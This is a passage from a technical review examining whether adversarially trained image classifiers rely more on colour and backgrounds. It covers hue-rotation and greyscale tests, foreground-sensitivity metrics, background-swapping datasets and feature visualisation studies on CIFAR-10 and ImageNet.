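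The greyscale rows help to explain this. Laidlaw and Feizi trained networks that convert every picture to shades of grey before classifying it, reasoning that this would make them immune to changes of hue. The standard greyscale network still fell to 4.1% under the attack, about as low as the standard colour network. The attack can also make some colours slightly lighter and others slightly darker, and the resulting changes in contrast between neighbouring pixels survive the conversion. A standard network's collapse under this attack is therefore weak evidence that it relies on hue, since a network without access to hue collapses too. Likewise, ℓ∞-trained networks may do better mostly because they resist small changes in brightness.

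The size of the change also matters. The RGB version of the attack let colours move three times as far as the usual ℓ∞ budget allows, yet the ℓ∞-trained network lost only 9.9 percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that moderate colour changes don't reduce these networks' accuracy much, although this kind of attack may not find the worst change. Hosseini and Poovendran allowed far larger changes, such as turning a blue picture orange.

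Without an attack, the greyscale network was only 3.9 points less accurate than the colour network. Colour therefore helps on CIFAR-10 but isn't necessary, at least for a network trained without it. Laidlaw and Feizi didn't train a greyscale network on ℓ∞ attacks, whose robust accuracy would have shown directly how much ordinary adversarial robustness depends on colour.

### Hue rotation and greyscale on ImageNet

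In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tested networks with fixed changes of colour instead of searching for a worst case. They mainly studied classifiers trained with the help of event cameras, which record changes in brightness, but included an adversarially trained network for comparison. They rotated the hue of every ImageNet validation picture in steps of 36 degrees, from 0 to 324, and averaged the accuracy over the ten angles. They also converted the pictures to greyscale. All the networks below are ResNet-34s.

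| Training | Unaltered | Average over ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.90% | 61.8% | 62.45% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.02% | 50.6% | 49.50% |
| Random noise | 74.35% | 62.6% | 63.32% |
| Stylised pictures added | 72.18% | 62.3% | 62.53% |

Averaged over the ten angles, the adversarially trained network is 11.2 points behind the standard one. Most of that gap has nothing to do with colour, because the network is already 7.9 points behind on unaltered pictures. Excluding 0 degrees, which leaves the picture unchanged, the standard network averages 60.5% over the other nine angles and the adversarially trained one averages 48.9%. Rotation therefore lowers the standard network's accuracy by 13.4 points and the adversarially trained network's by 17.1, a difference of 3.7 points.

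Of the nine networks that Kihara and colleagues compared, the adversarially trained one had the largest drop from its own accuracy at 0 degrees. The standard network's loss was concentrated at certain angles, as we would expect if some false colours are more misleading than others.

In greyscale, the standard network lost 11.5 points and kept 85% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the adversarially trained one lost 16.5 points and kept 75%. This test is a useful check on the rotations, because rotating the hue also changes which parts of a picture are light and which are dark. A vivid blue and a vivid yellow can have the same "value" in the hue–saturation–value description, but the yellow looks much brighter. Greyscale conversion keeps the apparent brightness roughly as it was and adds no false colour. The adversarially trained network's extra loss is as large in greyscale as under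 rotation, so false colours or altered brightness can't be the whole explanation, and that network probably was using colour more.

However, the two networks differ in more than their exposure to attacks. The standard network trained for 120 passes through the data and the adversarially trained one for 50. The standard network's training also included random erasing of patches and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations to each picture, some of which change its colours. Kihara and colleagues left both methods out of adversarial training so that they would not interfere with the attacks. Training on altered colours should help a network cope with them later, so this difference alone could produce some of the extra loss.

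Learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also differed, but these are less of a concern because the network trained with random noise used the same values of both as the adversarially trained one and still lost about as much accuracy as the standard network. The noise-trained network did have RandAugment and the full 120 passes, so those two differences remain possible causes.

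Another result suggests how much the training procedure can matter. Kihara and colleagues retrained the standard network for 300 passes with a more modern procedure, which also blends pairs of training pictures. Its loss over the nine rotations fell from 13.4 points to 12.0. This 1.4-point drop is less than half of the 3.7-point gap between the adversarially trained network and the standard one. But the standard network already used RandAugment, and removing RandAugment could have a larger effect. Training a standard network for 50 passes without it would show whether it does.

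The colour results may also describe a network much less robust than its training budget suggests. The adversarially trained network was trained on attacks of up to 8/255, yet Kihara and colleagues report no results for budgets above 1/255 because all their networks collapsed beyond that point. Changes of 2 levels should barely affect a network that had learned to withstand changes of 8, so something seems to have weakened the training.

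Kihara and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the linear theory's. The attacks in training make small changes to individual pixels, so the network learns nothing from them about changes that affect all colours together. Adversarial training also discourages the use of fine texture, which may make the network rely more on the remaining cues, including colour. None of their experiments separates these two effects.

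### A preference for shape does not rule out colour

Adversarially trained networks depend on colour despite their reputation for recognising shapes. That reputation comes partly from tests with cue-conflict pictures, which combine the outline of one class with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the outline, counting only answers that match one of the two classes. In Kihara and colleagues' tests, it was 0.572 for the adversarially trained network, 0.212 for the standard one and 0.959 for people.

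The network with the strongest shape bias was therefore also the one that lost the most accuracy when hues changed. These results are compatible because cue-conflict pictures test only whether a network classifies by shape or by texture, and a network that favours shape there can still use colour in ordinary photographs. Similarly, the network trained with stylised pictures, whose textures come from paintings, had a shape bias of 0.428, twice the standard network's, but almost the same accuracy in greyscale.

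The adversarially trained network was also not especially good at recognising shapes alone. It scored 29.78% on pictures reduced to pure black and white, compared with 41.39% for the standard network, and 4.43% on outlines, compared with 10.83%. It was 2.4 points behind on sketches, and both networks scored about 3% on silhouettes. Its lower overall accuracy accounts for some of the difference.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppress shape, texture or colour and measure the effect, instead of using forced choices. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. Models for everyday photographs relied chiefly on shape, models for medical images more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. How much a network relies on colour thus depends heavily on what it has to classify, so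 the ImageNet results may not hold for CIFAR-10.

### Coarse patterns and colour

Studies of spatial frequency test whether a network responds to coarse or fine patterns. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, split CIFAR-10 pictures and their attacked versions into low, middle and high frequencies, then combined parts of each, for example the low frequencies of the attacked picture with the high frequencies of the original. The attack's middle and high frequencies caused the errors in a standard ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies caused them in an adversarially trained one.

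Chen and colleagues also blurred attacked pictures to different degrees. Standard convolutional networks got few heavily blurred pictures right. As the blur decreased, their accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, because the finer detail included the harmful part of the attack. Adversarially trained networks showed no such sudden fall. Attacks designed against them contained more low and middle frequencies than attacks on standard networks, which makes sense if an attack works best on the patterns a network uses.

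Kihara and colleagues' noise test on ImageNet gives the same impression. Their standard network lost 29.6 points under random noise confined to very high frequencies, while the adversarially trained one lost only 1.5. The adversarially trained network lost 16.5 points in greyscale, so it was much more sensitive to the loss of colour than to fine noise.

Frequency results alone can't show that a network uses colour, because coarse shapes are low-frequency too. The usual way of measuring frequencies also discards information about colour. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for instance, computes the strength of each frequency in an attack and averages it over pictures and over the red, green and blue channels. After averaging, an attack that makes a picture bluer and less red looks the same as one that makes it uniformly lighter.

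A bias towards coarse patterns, or low spatial frequencies, does not guarantee robustness either. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares two networks trained to favour low frequencies with seven whose training drew on brain data. The first two shifted much further towards low frequencies than the other seven but gained only a little robustness. Adversarial training must therefore do more than move a network towards low frequencies.

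### Three claims of different strength

The evidence that adversarially trained networks use colour is strong. On CIFAR-10 they classify flat squares of colour clearly better than chance, and on ImageNet the one network tested lost a quarter of its accuracy when the images were turned grey. Some of that loss may be due to the network's unfamiliarity with grey images, but this can't explain the CIFAR-10 results on flat colours.

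Adversarially trained networks probably rely on colour more than standard networks do, but the evidence is only moderate. Tests with flat pictures, greyscale, hue rotation and different frame colours all support this, though each has a weakness, and the weaknesses differ. Flat pictures may confuse standard networks, while the greyscale and hue results come from a single pair of networks with different training procedures. On CIFAR-10, the evidence comes mainly from the flat pictures. The extra reliance also looks modest, at around 4 to 5 points of accuracy on ImageNet.

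Whether this reliance harms adversarially trained networks depends on how much the colours change. When images were recoloured by up to about 25 levels, these networks did far better than standard ones. Large changes of hue harm both kinds of network, and on ImageNet they seem to harm the adversarially trained one somewhat more. The evidence for extra harm on CIFAR-10 is weak, because the only test with large changes reduced the accuracy of both kinds to nearly zero.

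All of these tests use artificial pictures. The hand-labelled background colours of the CIFAR-10 test set would allow a test with ordinary photographs, but nobody appears to have used them to study adversarially trained networks. Chiu and colleagues applied them to standard networks and to networks trained with various altered pictures. If adversarial training increases reliance on the sky, the share of misclassified birds that are mistaken for aeroplanes should be higher against blue backgrounds than against green ones, and this difference should be greater for an adversarially trained network than for a standard one.

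## Backgrounds and larger image collections

Nothing in the linear theory is specific to colour. If adversarial training can favour a blue average colour, it can also favour other background patterns that predict the class and are hard to disturb, such as the water around a ship. This is hard to check on CIFAR-10 because objects are difficult to separate from their surroundings at 32 × 32 pixels. Most tests use ImageNet, whose larger photographs let researchers mask the object or cut it out.

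Besides proving their theorem, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each architecture was trained at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared each network with a standard one of the same architecture on five image collections: RIVAL10, Salient ImageNet-1M, ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and ObjectNet.

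### Noise on the object and noise behind it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10 from about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes that match those of CIFAR-10. Each picture has a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. They add random noise to the object's pixels only and record the accuracy, *a*_fg. Then they add noise of the same strength to the background only and record *a*_bg. A network that depends mainly on the object should do worse in the first case. Relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS, is

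$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{fg}+a_{bg}}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap between two accuracies with this average. Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, and the largest possible gap is 60 points (100% and 40%), so the RFS is 0.33. A network less affected by noise might score 95% and 85%. Its gap is half as large, but its RFS is higher, at 0.5, because accuracies that average 90% can differ by at most 20 points. RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object does.

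Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used seven noise strengths, from 30 to 210 levels out of 255. They retrained only the last layer of each network on RIVAL10. All the networks then classified at least 90% of the clean pictures correctly, so differences in general ability should matter little. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, far below standard ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when plain grey replaced the background. Ships were unusual among the classes because, in many networks, noise around the ship often did more harm than noise on it.

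In the larger suite of twenty, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training lowered RFS, and larger budgets lowered it further, whereas the original RIVAL10 study had found that budget size made little difference.

Noise is an imperfect way to find out what a network uses, though. It hides the background but also adds its own pattern, which could disrupt the predictions of a network that had ignored the original background.

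Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied the same formula to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their masks mark core regions, so they call the result relative core sensitivity, or RCS. They compared 42 networks and found an average RCS of 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for adversarially trained ones. Their detailed results show that the fall comes entirely from the larger of two ℓ2 budgets:

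| Network | Clean accuracy | Points lost, noise outside core | Points lost, noise on core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | 86.4% | 11.1 | 47.4 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 3 | 80.8% | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 1 | 91.7% | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 |

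The ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 has a much lower RCS than the standard one, even though it lost less accuracy to background noise. Its RCS is low partly because it also lost less accuracy to noise on the object, and partly because the formula allows for accuracies up to 100%, while this network classifies only 82% of the clean pictures correctly. Of the total accuracy lost to the two kinds of noise, background noise accounts for 18% in the standard ResNet-50 and 16% in the one trained at ε = 3. For ResNet-18, the share rises from 15% to 20%. The evidence from this comparison is therefore mixed, and weaker than the averages suggest.

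Moayeri and colleagues also measured RCS on their own suite. RCS fell as the ℓ2 budget grew, but ℓ∞ training did not lower it.

Singla and colleagues also examined errors on pictures without added noise. People had labelled the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as core or spurious for each class. For each class, the researchers compared the pictures that the network wrongly assigned to it with those it assigned correctly. In 84 of 324 classes, the wrongly assigned pictures had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, while the reverse was true in 17. For example, the network mistook a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. The analysis did not include a standard network, so it is evidence that adversarially trained networks rely on spurious features, but not that they do so more than standard networks.

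### Swapping the background

Replacing a background with a real one from another picture avoids the problem of unfamiliar noise. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* for ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a class chosen at random. The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random-class backgrounds. Both kinds of picture have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the gap isolates the effect of a misleading background.

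Waterbirds also consists of composite pictures, made by pasting land birds and water birds onto land or water scenes. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues again kept the networks' features fixed and trained a new last layer, then compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

| Test | ℓ2-trained networks with a larger gap than the standard one | ℓ∞-trained networks with a larger gap |
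|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Some of the differences are large. Switching from same-class backgrounds to backgrounds from random classes reduced accuracy by a relative 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Five other architectures, each with an ℓ2 budget of 3, gave similar results.

ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, and 113 of its classes also occur in ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on these photographs than standard networks did. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet pictures, both kinds of network kept about the same share. Because ImageNet-C leaves each object in its usual surroundings, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarially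 trained networks are at a disadvantage only when spurious correlations break. But ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and the object's rotation, which can make objects harder to recognise whatever the background, so the pictures of objects pasted onto other backgrounds are better evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

### Could lower accuracy explain it?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks tend to have larger background gaps. Among the standard networks they tested, a ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0 points, while a small MobileNet with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet had a gap of 13.6 points. The MobileNet's gap is 19.5% of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, slightly more than the 18.9% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose ImageNet accuracy is 56.1%. Adversarial training might therefore widen the gap simply by making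 the classifier less accurate.

Comparing ℓ2 with ℓ∞ training suggests that low accuracy is not the whole explanation. Moayeri and colleagues' suite contains ten pairs of ℓ2- and ℓ∞-trained networks with roughly equal clean accuracy, and in nine of them the ℓ2-trained network is slightly more accurate. If low accuracy alone widened the gap, the ℓ∞-trained networks should have gaps at least as large. Instead, the effect was stronger after ℓ2 training, as the linear theory predicts. This is good evidence that ℓ2 training itself increases reliance on backgrounds. For ℓ∞ training, five or six networks out of ten is about what we would expect if it had no effect. This mixed result is compatible with Wang, Pan and Wang's analysis, in which ℓ∞ attacks can either raise or lower reliance on a spurious feature.

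Moayeri and colleagues and Singla and colleagues both took their adversarially trained networks from the same public collection, released in 2020, so any peculiarity in how those networks were trained would affect both sets of results.

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less easily misled by a wrong background, but were also better at classifying pictures from the background alone. Calling such networks "less dependent on backgrounds" can therefore be misleading. They can extract more information from backgrounds, but they also get better evidence from the object, which can outweigh a wrong background.

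Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet-9 to test whether backgrounds help a network under attack. They fine-tuned one copy of each network on pictures with same-class backgrounds and another on pictures with random backgrounds, then attacked each copy on test pictures with the same type of background it was fine-tuned on. Informative backgrounds raised clean accuracy, and in nearly all cases they raised accuracy under attack by more. This extends their colour-shift result on CIFAR-10 to a natural cue and to adversarially trained networks.

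### More shape and more background

Other research seems to favour adversarial training. Zhang and Zhu concluded in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that it makes networks depend less on texture and more on shape. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and two collections of larger pictures, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. As a control, they included an undertrained standard network with clean accuracy closer to that of the adversarially trained ones. The background tests lacked this control.

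One test redrew each picture in the style of a random painting, which changes textures but keeps the overall shapes. Another pushed every colour value towards 0 or 1, which removes fine texture but leaves strong outlines. The table gives each network's accuracy on the pictures it had classified correctly before the change.

| Training | Painted, Caltech-256 | Painted, Tiny ImageNet | Saturated, Caltech-256 | Saturated, Tiny ImageNet |
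|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 7.3% | 20.0% | 1.9% |
| Standard, undertrained | 9.8% | 7.2% | 23.1% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 19.8% | 18.8% | 51.9% | 34.0% |

Zhang and Zhu also cut pictures into square patches and shuffled them, which destroys large shapes but keeps local texture. In most of these tests, adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than standard ones. Shuffling doesn't change a picture's average colour, so these networks can't have been relying on average colour alone.

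The other tests separate shape from colour less well. Saturation turns every pixel into one of eight colours, but a large area of sky may still look different from a large area of grass. Zhang and Zhu also removed the high frequencies from Caltech-256 pictures. An adversarially trained network kept 71.1% accuracy on these and the standard network 15.8%, but blurred pictures retain smooth backgrounds as well as rough outlines. Their saliency maps for adversarially trained networks follow the contours of objects, but such maps can fail to show reliance on backgrounds. In the RIVAL10 study, saliency maps overlapped the object about equally in networks with very different RFS values.

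*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on part of the shape result. It criticises the cue-conflict test for scoring only the ratio between shape and texture answers, so that a network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right looks the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard for people to read, especially the textures.

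Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and measured how highly each network ranked the correct answer among all its classes. On the older test, their twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed a strong, statistically significant preference for shape compared with the baseline. On the new test, the difference was not significant (p = 0.49), and adversarial training did not make the networks more sensitive to either cue. Their apparent preference for shape may have come from a loss of sensitivity to texture.

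Losing texture could also increase a network's reliance on backgrounds, much as Kihara and colleagues suggested for colour. Fine texture such as fur or feathers is often part of the object, so a network that stops using it loses core evidence. Suppose a network bases its decisions 50% on the object's texture, 30% on its outline and 20% on the background. If it stops using texture and keeps the other two in the same proportion, the outline accounts for 60% and the background for 40%. Both shares have doubled, although the network is no better at using either cue.

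These percentages are only an illustration, but the explanation fits several of the findings. It would account for a higher shape score without greater sensitivity to shape, and for Singla and colleagues' ResNet-50, which became less sensitive to noise on the object without losing more accuracy to noise in the background. The shape tests and the background tests therefore don't contradict each other.

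### Transformers

All the adversarially trained networks in these studies are convolutional, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers. The evidence about standard transformers is mixed. Singla and colleagues found an average RCS of 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks, which suggests that transformers rely more on backgrounds. In the RIVAL10 study, however, transformers performed well on images with greyed-out backgrounds, and their RFS rose as the noise grew stronger. Singla and colleagues used a single noise strength of about 64 levels, near the lower end of the RIVAL10 range, which may explain much of the disagreement.

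Newer work tests transformers on changed backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, tests one on Waterbirds, but its purpose is to evaluate a method for reducing reliance on backgrounds. It is still an open question whether adversarial training shifts a transformer towards backgrounds, as ℓ2 training seems to do with ResNets.

### Why a small dataset may be worse

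ℓ∞ training lowered the networks' relative sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the background features, which in their theory decides whether ℓ∞ training favours them. Among 1,000 classes, many have similar surroundings, so a small change can make a background fit the wrong class. With ten very different classes, it takes a larger change. They also remark that ImageNet's diversity weakens the correlation between backgrounds and classes.

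If they are right, ℓ∞ training is most likely to increase reliance on the background when a dataset has a few broad classes and repetitive backgrounds. CIFAR-10 fits that description, and RIVAL10 has the same ten classes. But the networks tested on RIVAL10 had learned their features from all of ImageNet, so the results don't directly show what happens when a network learns from a small dataset.

Xiao and colleagues tested two related explanations with standard networks. They divided nine broad classes into 144 narrow ones without changing the pictures, which reduced the background gap from 15.6 to 13.3 points. They also varied the number of pictures sixteenfold, which barely changed the gap. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for one trained on the nine classes alone. They could not explain this difference but suggested that pictures from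 other classes might be responsible. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a related finding that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

Adding a wider range of subjects may therefore weaken a background correlation more than adding pictures of the same kind, which may do little. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes with 5,000 training pictures each, which makes it closer to ImageNet-9, with nine classes and 5,045 training pictures each, than to the full ImageNet. Tests of ImageNet-trained networks could therefore underestimate how much a network trained only on CIFAR-10 relies on sky or water.

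## What a recognisable feature visualisation shows

The tests so far compare a network's answers on different pictures. Researchers can also make a picture that strongly activates one of the network's internal features, a technique called feature visualisation. Adversarially trained networks often produce clear pictures, but this does not prove that they have learned what objects look like, because a clear picture may show the sky behind an object rather than part of the object, such as a wing.

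### Gradient ascent on one feature

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the last layer before the class scores. They call its list of activations the representation, *R*(*x*), and each class score is a weighted sum of these activations. To visualise activation number *i*, they start from a picture *x*₀, which can be a photograph or random noise, and look for the change that makes the activation as large as possible:

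$$x' = x_0+\delta^{*},\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\,R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

The search, called gradient ascent, changes the image in small steps, as the attacks in adversarial training do. It raises the activation instead of the loss, and the total change does not have to be small.

Standard networks often produced pictures that looked like the starting picture or contained unrecognisable patterns. ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ℓ2 attacks produced recognisable patterns, and maximising the same activation gave the same pattern from different starting pictures. The test photographs with the highest activations also contained that pattern. By stopping the search early, Engstrom and colleagues could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and leave the rest intact.

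Other researchers had already made attractive pictures from standard networks by adding constraints to the search, such as small random shifts of the picture between steps. This makes it hard to know how much of the result comes from the network rather than the constraints. Plain gradient ascent on an adversarially trained network avoids this problem.

Engstrom and colleagues also changed one picture until its representation matched that of a target picture. With a standard network, they could match the representations closely while the first picture still looked like itself. When they used an adversarially trained network, the changed picture came to resemble the target, even if the target's class was absent from the training data. They describe the adversarially trained network's representations as approximately invertible, because the activations are enough to roughly reconstruct the picture.

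A recognisable reconstruction is good evidence that the representation contains much of what people see in a picture. But an accurate reconstruction of an aeroplane in flight includes the sky, so the representation must also contain information about the sky. Inversion doesn't show how much weight the "aeroplane" score gives to the aeroplane or to the sky.

In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) applied these methods to CIFAR-10, comparing a standard ResNet-18 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In one experiment, the search maximised the score of a whole class. The adversarially trained network's pictures looked more like real objects. They were also closer to real photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance of 88, compared with 152 for the standard network's pictures. This distance compares two sets of pictures using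 another network's features. Boychev concludes that the adversarially trained network's features are closer to the real ones.

This conclusion is doubtful for colour. Each starting picture was drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to test images of the class, so a starting picture for "aeroplane" would already tend to have the colours of aeroplane photographs. This can't explain the difference between the two networks, because the searches for both started from the same kind of picture, but it makes natural colours weak evidence of what either network had learned. The Fréchet distance also compares whole images, so a realistic sky can improve it as much as a realistic wing.

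### Four steps from a picture to a good feature

If visualising a feature that contributes to the "aeroplane" score of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network turns the picture blue, the feature could be as simple as average blue. The gradient of average blue is the same for all 1,024 blue values, so an ascent step of length 0.5 raises each of them by about 4 levels out of 255. After 60 such steps, nearly every blue value has reached its maximum, whatever the starting picture showed.

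To conclude from this picture that the network has learned a good feature for recognising aeroplanes, we would need four things to be true:

1. The picture is recognisable.
2. People name the cue correctly.
3. The network uses that cue for its decision.
4. The cue belongs to the class.

Adversarial training helps most with recognisability. A blue picture is easy to recognise as blue, and many people would see a sky in it.

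### Naming the cue

The blue picture could come from a feature that responds to sky, to water, to anything blue or to any smooth blue area. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can work out what a unit in a network responds to. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic visualisations. The study covered 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers.

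With synthetic visualisations, participants did substantially better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on a standard one. Photographs were still far more helpful for every network, and they can be used without adversarial training. With photographs, about 80% of answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing, and the differences between networks were mostly not significant. The 80% is a favourable figure, because the two photographs in each trial were among those that activated the unit most and least. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones.

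Participants could also choose the correct image while misidentifying the feature. Someone who mistook a blueness feature for a sky feature would still correctly choose a clear sky over a forest. The mistake would show only with a picture that has blue but no sky, such as a blue car in a garage.

### From activation to decision

A visualisation is an unusual input, so a unit's response to it may have little to do with its response to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to an image classifier. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture. It passes on the original unit's response for photographs and an unrelated unit's response for synthetic pictures. This let the researchers make the visualisations show anything, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy on ImageNet fell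 only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody is likely to have hidden such a circuit in a CIFAR-10 network. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined unmodified networks, and found that these networks process visualisations with largely different units from those they use for photographs of the class the visualisations are meant to represent. This is a serious problem for visualisations of standard networks, but may be a smaller one for adversarially trained networks, because Engstrom and colleagues found the same patterns in visualisations of those networks and in the photographs with the highest activations.

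A unit that responds to sky in photographs may hardly affect the network's answer. Its average contribution to a class score is its average activation multiplied by its weight for that class. If a sky unit has an average activation of 2 on aeroplane pictures and a weight of 0.01 for "aeroplane", it adds an average of 0.02 to that score. A wing unit with an average activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5. A large contribution is better evidence that the network uses a unit, but the answer may not depend on that unit if others supply the same information. Researchers can test this by fixing the unit's activation at a constant value and counting how many answers change.

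### Whether the cue belongs to the class

Suppose the feature responds to sky and many "aeroplane" answers depend on it. We can judge from what we know about aeroplanes that sky is not part of what makes something an aeroplane, since an aeroplane in a hangar is still an aeroplane.

A visualisation made from the network cannot show whether a feature is core or spurious, because the network is trained on class numbers, not definitions. If the makers of CIFAR-10 had named class 0 "things seen in the sky" instead of "aeroplane" but had chosen the same pictures, training would have produced the same network, with identical weights and visualisations. Yet sky would be a core feature of the renamed class, while it is a spurious feature of "aeroplane".

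Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found that one unit in an adversarially trained ImageNet network responds to flowers. This feature is core for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features they identified, 63.8% were core for some other class.

People can also disagree about what belongs to a class. In an early trial for *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), the instructions described a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Some participants then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi changed the question to whether the attribute was part of the object, which changed the answer for limbs even though the visualisations were the same.

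### Readable features as a way to find spurious ones

A readable feature can be useful even when it is a bad one. If a feature clearly responds to sky, someone who knows about aeroplanes can see the problem, but they could not judge a pattern that looks like noise. In one of Boychev's ImageNet examples, an adversarially trained network misclassified a padlock. A map of the influential pixels suggested that the network had relied on the background, which made the mistake understandable.

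Singla and Feizi turned this idea into a systematic search. They used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units with the largest average contribution to the class score. Five paid workers then judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the photographs altered by gradient ascent to strengthen the feature. They also saw a definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs.

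If most of the workers placed the feature on a separate object or in the background, Singla and Feizi labelled it spurious. Wang and colleagues later extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| | Salient ImageNet | Spuriosity Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 |
| Combinations of class and feature | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Judged spurious | 160 (14%) | 630 (13%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |

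In the smaller study, all five features were spurious for the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so looking at more than five features per class would probably reveal more of them.

The labels also held for photographs the workers had not seen. For each spurious feature, Singla and Feizi took the 65 pictures that activated it most from the class's training set. A second group of workers compared the top five with the bottom five, and for 152 of the 160 features most workers said the heatmaps marked the same thing.

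To test whether the features matter to other networks, Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. For drakes (male ducks), the network got 95.4% of the unaltered pictures right. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. A visualisation of one network had thus led to a correct prediction about another.

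To avoid artificial noise, Wang and colleagues scored real photographs by how strongly each activated the spurious features of its class. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation photographs per class. All 89 networks they tested were less accurate when the spurious features were weak or absent, typically by 10 to 30 points. The same classes tended to have large gaps across networks, with an average correlation of 0.69. Adversarially trained networks did worse on the low-scoring photographs than their accuracy on the high-scoring ones would predict.

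Low-scoring pictures may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual viewpoint, so the gaps do not measure only reliance on the spurious feature. But in about 16% of the classes, networks did worse when that feature was strong. For car wheels, accuracy was 54 points lower on pictures that also showed much of the car's body, a feature that is also evidence for the various classes of car.

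Both studies depended mainly on photographs with heatmaps, which may limit what they show about colour. In explaining their answers, workers in the first study mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times and the synthetic "amplified" pictures only 29 times. Heatmaps work well for a patch of sky, but a feature that averages colour over the whole picture has no particular location. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss cues that are not tied to a region.

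### Features that people cannot read

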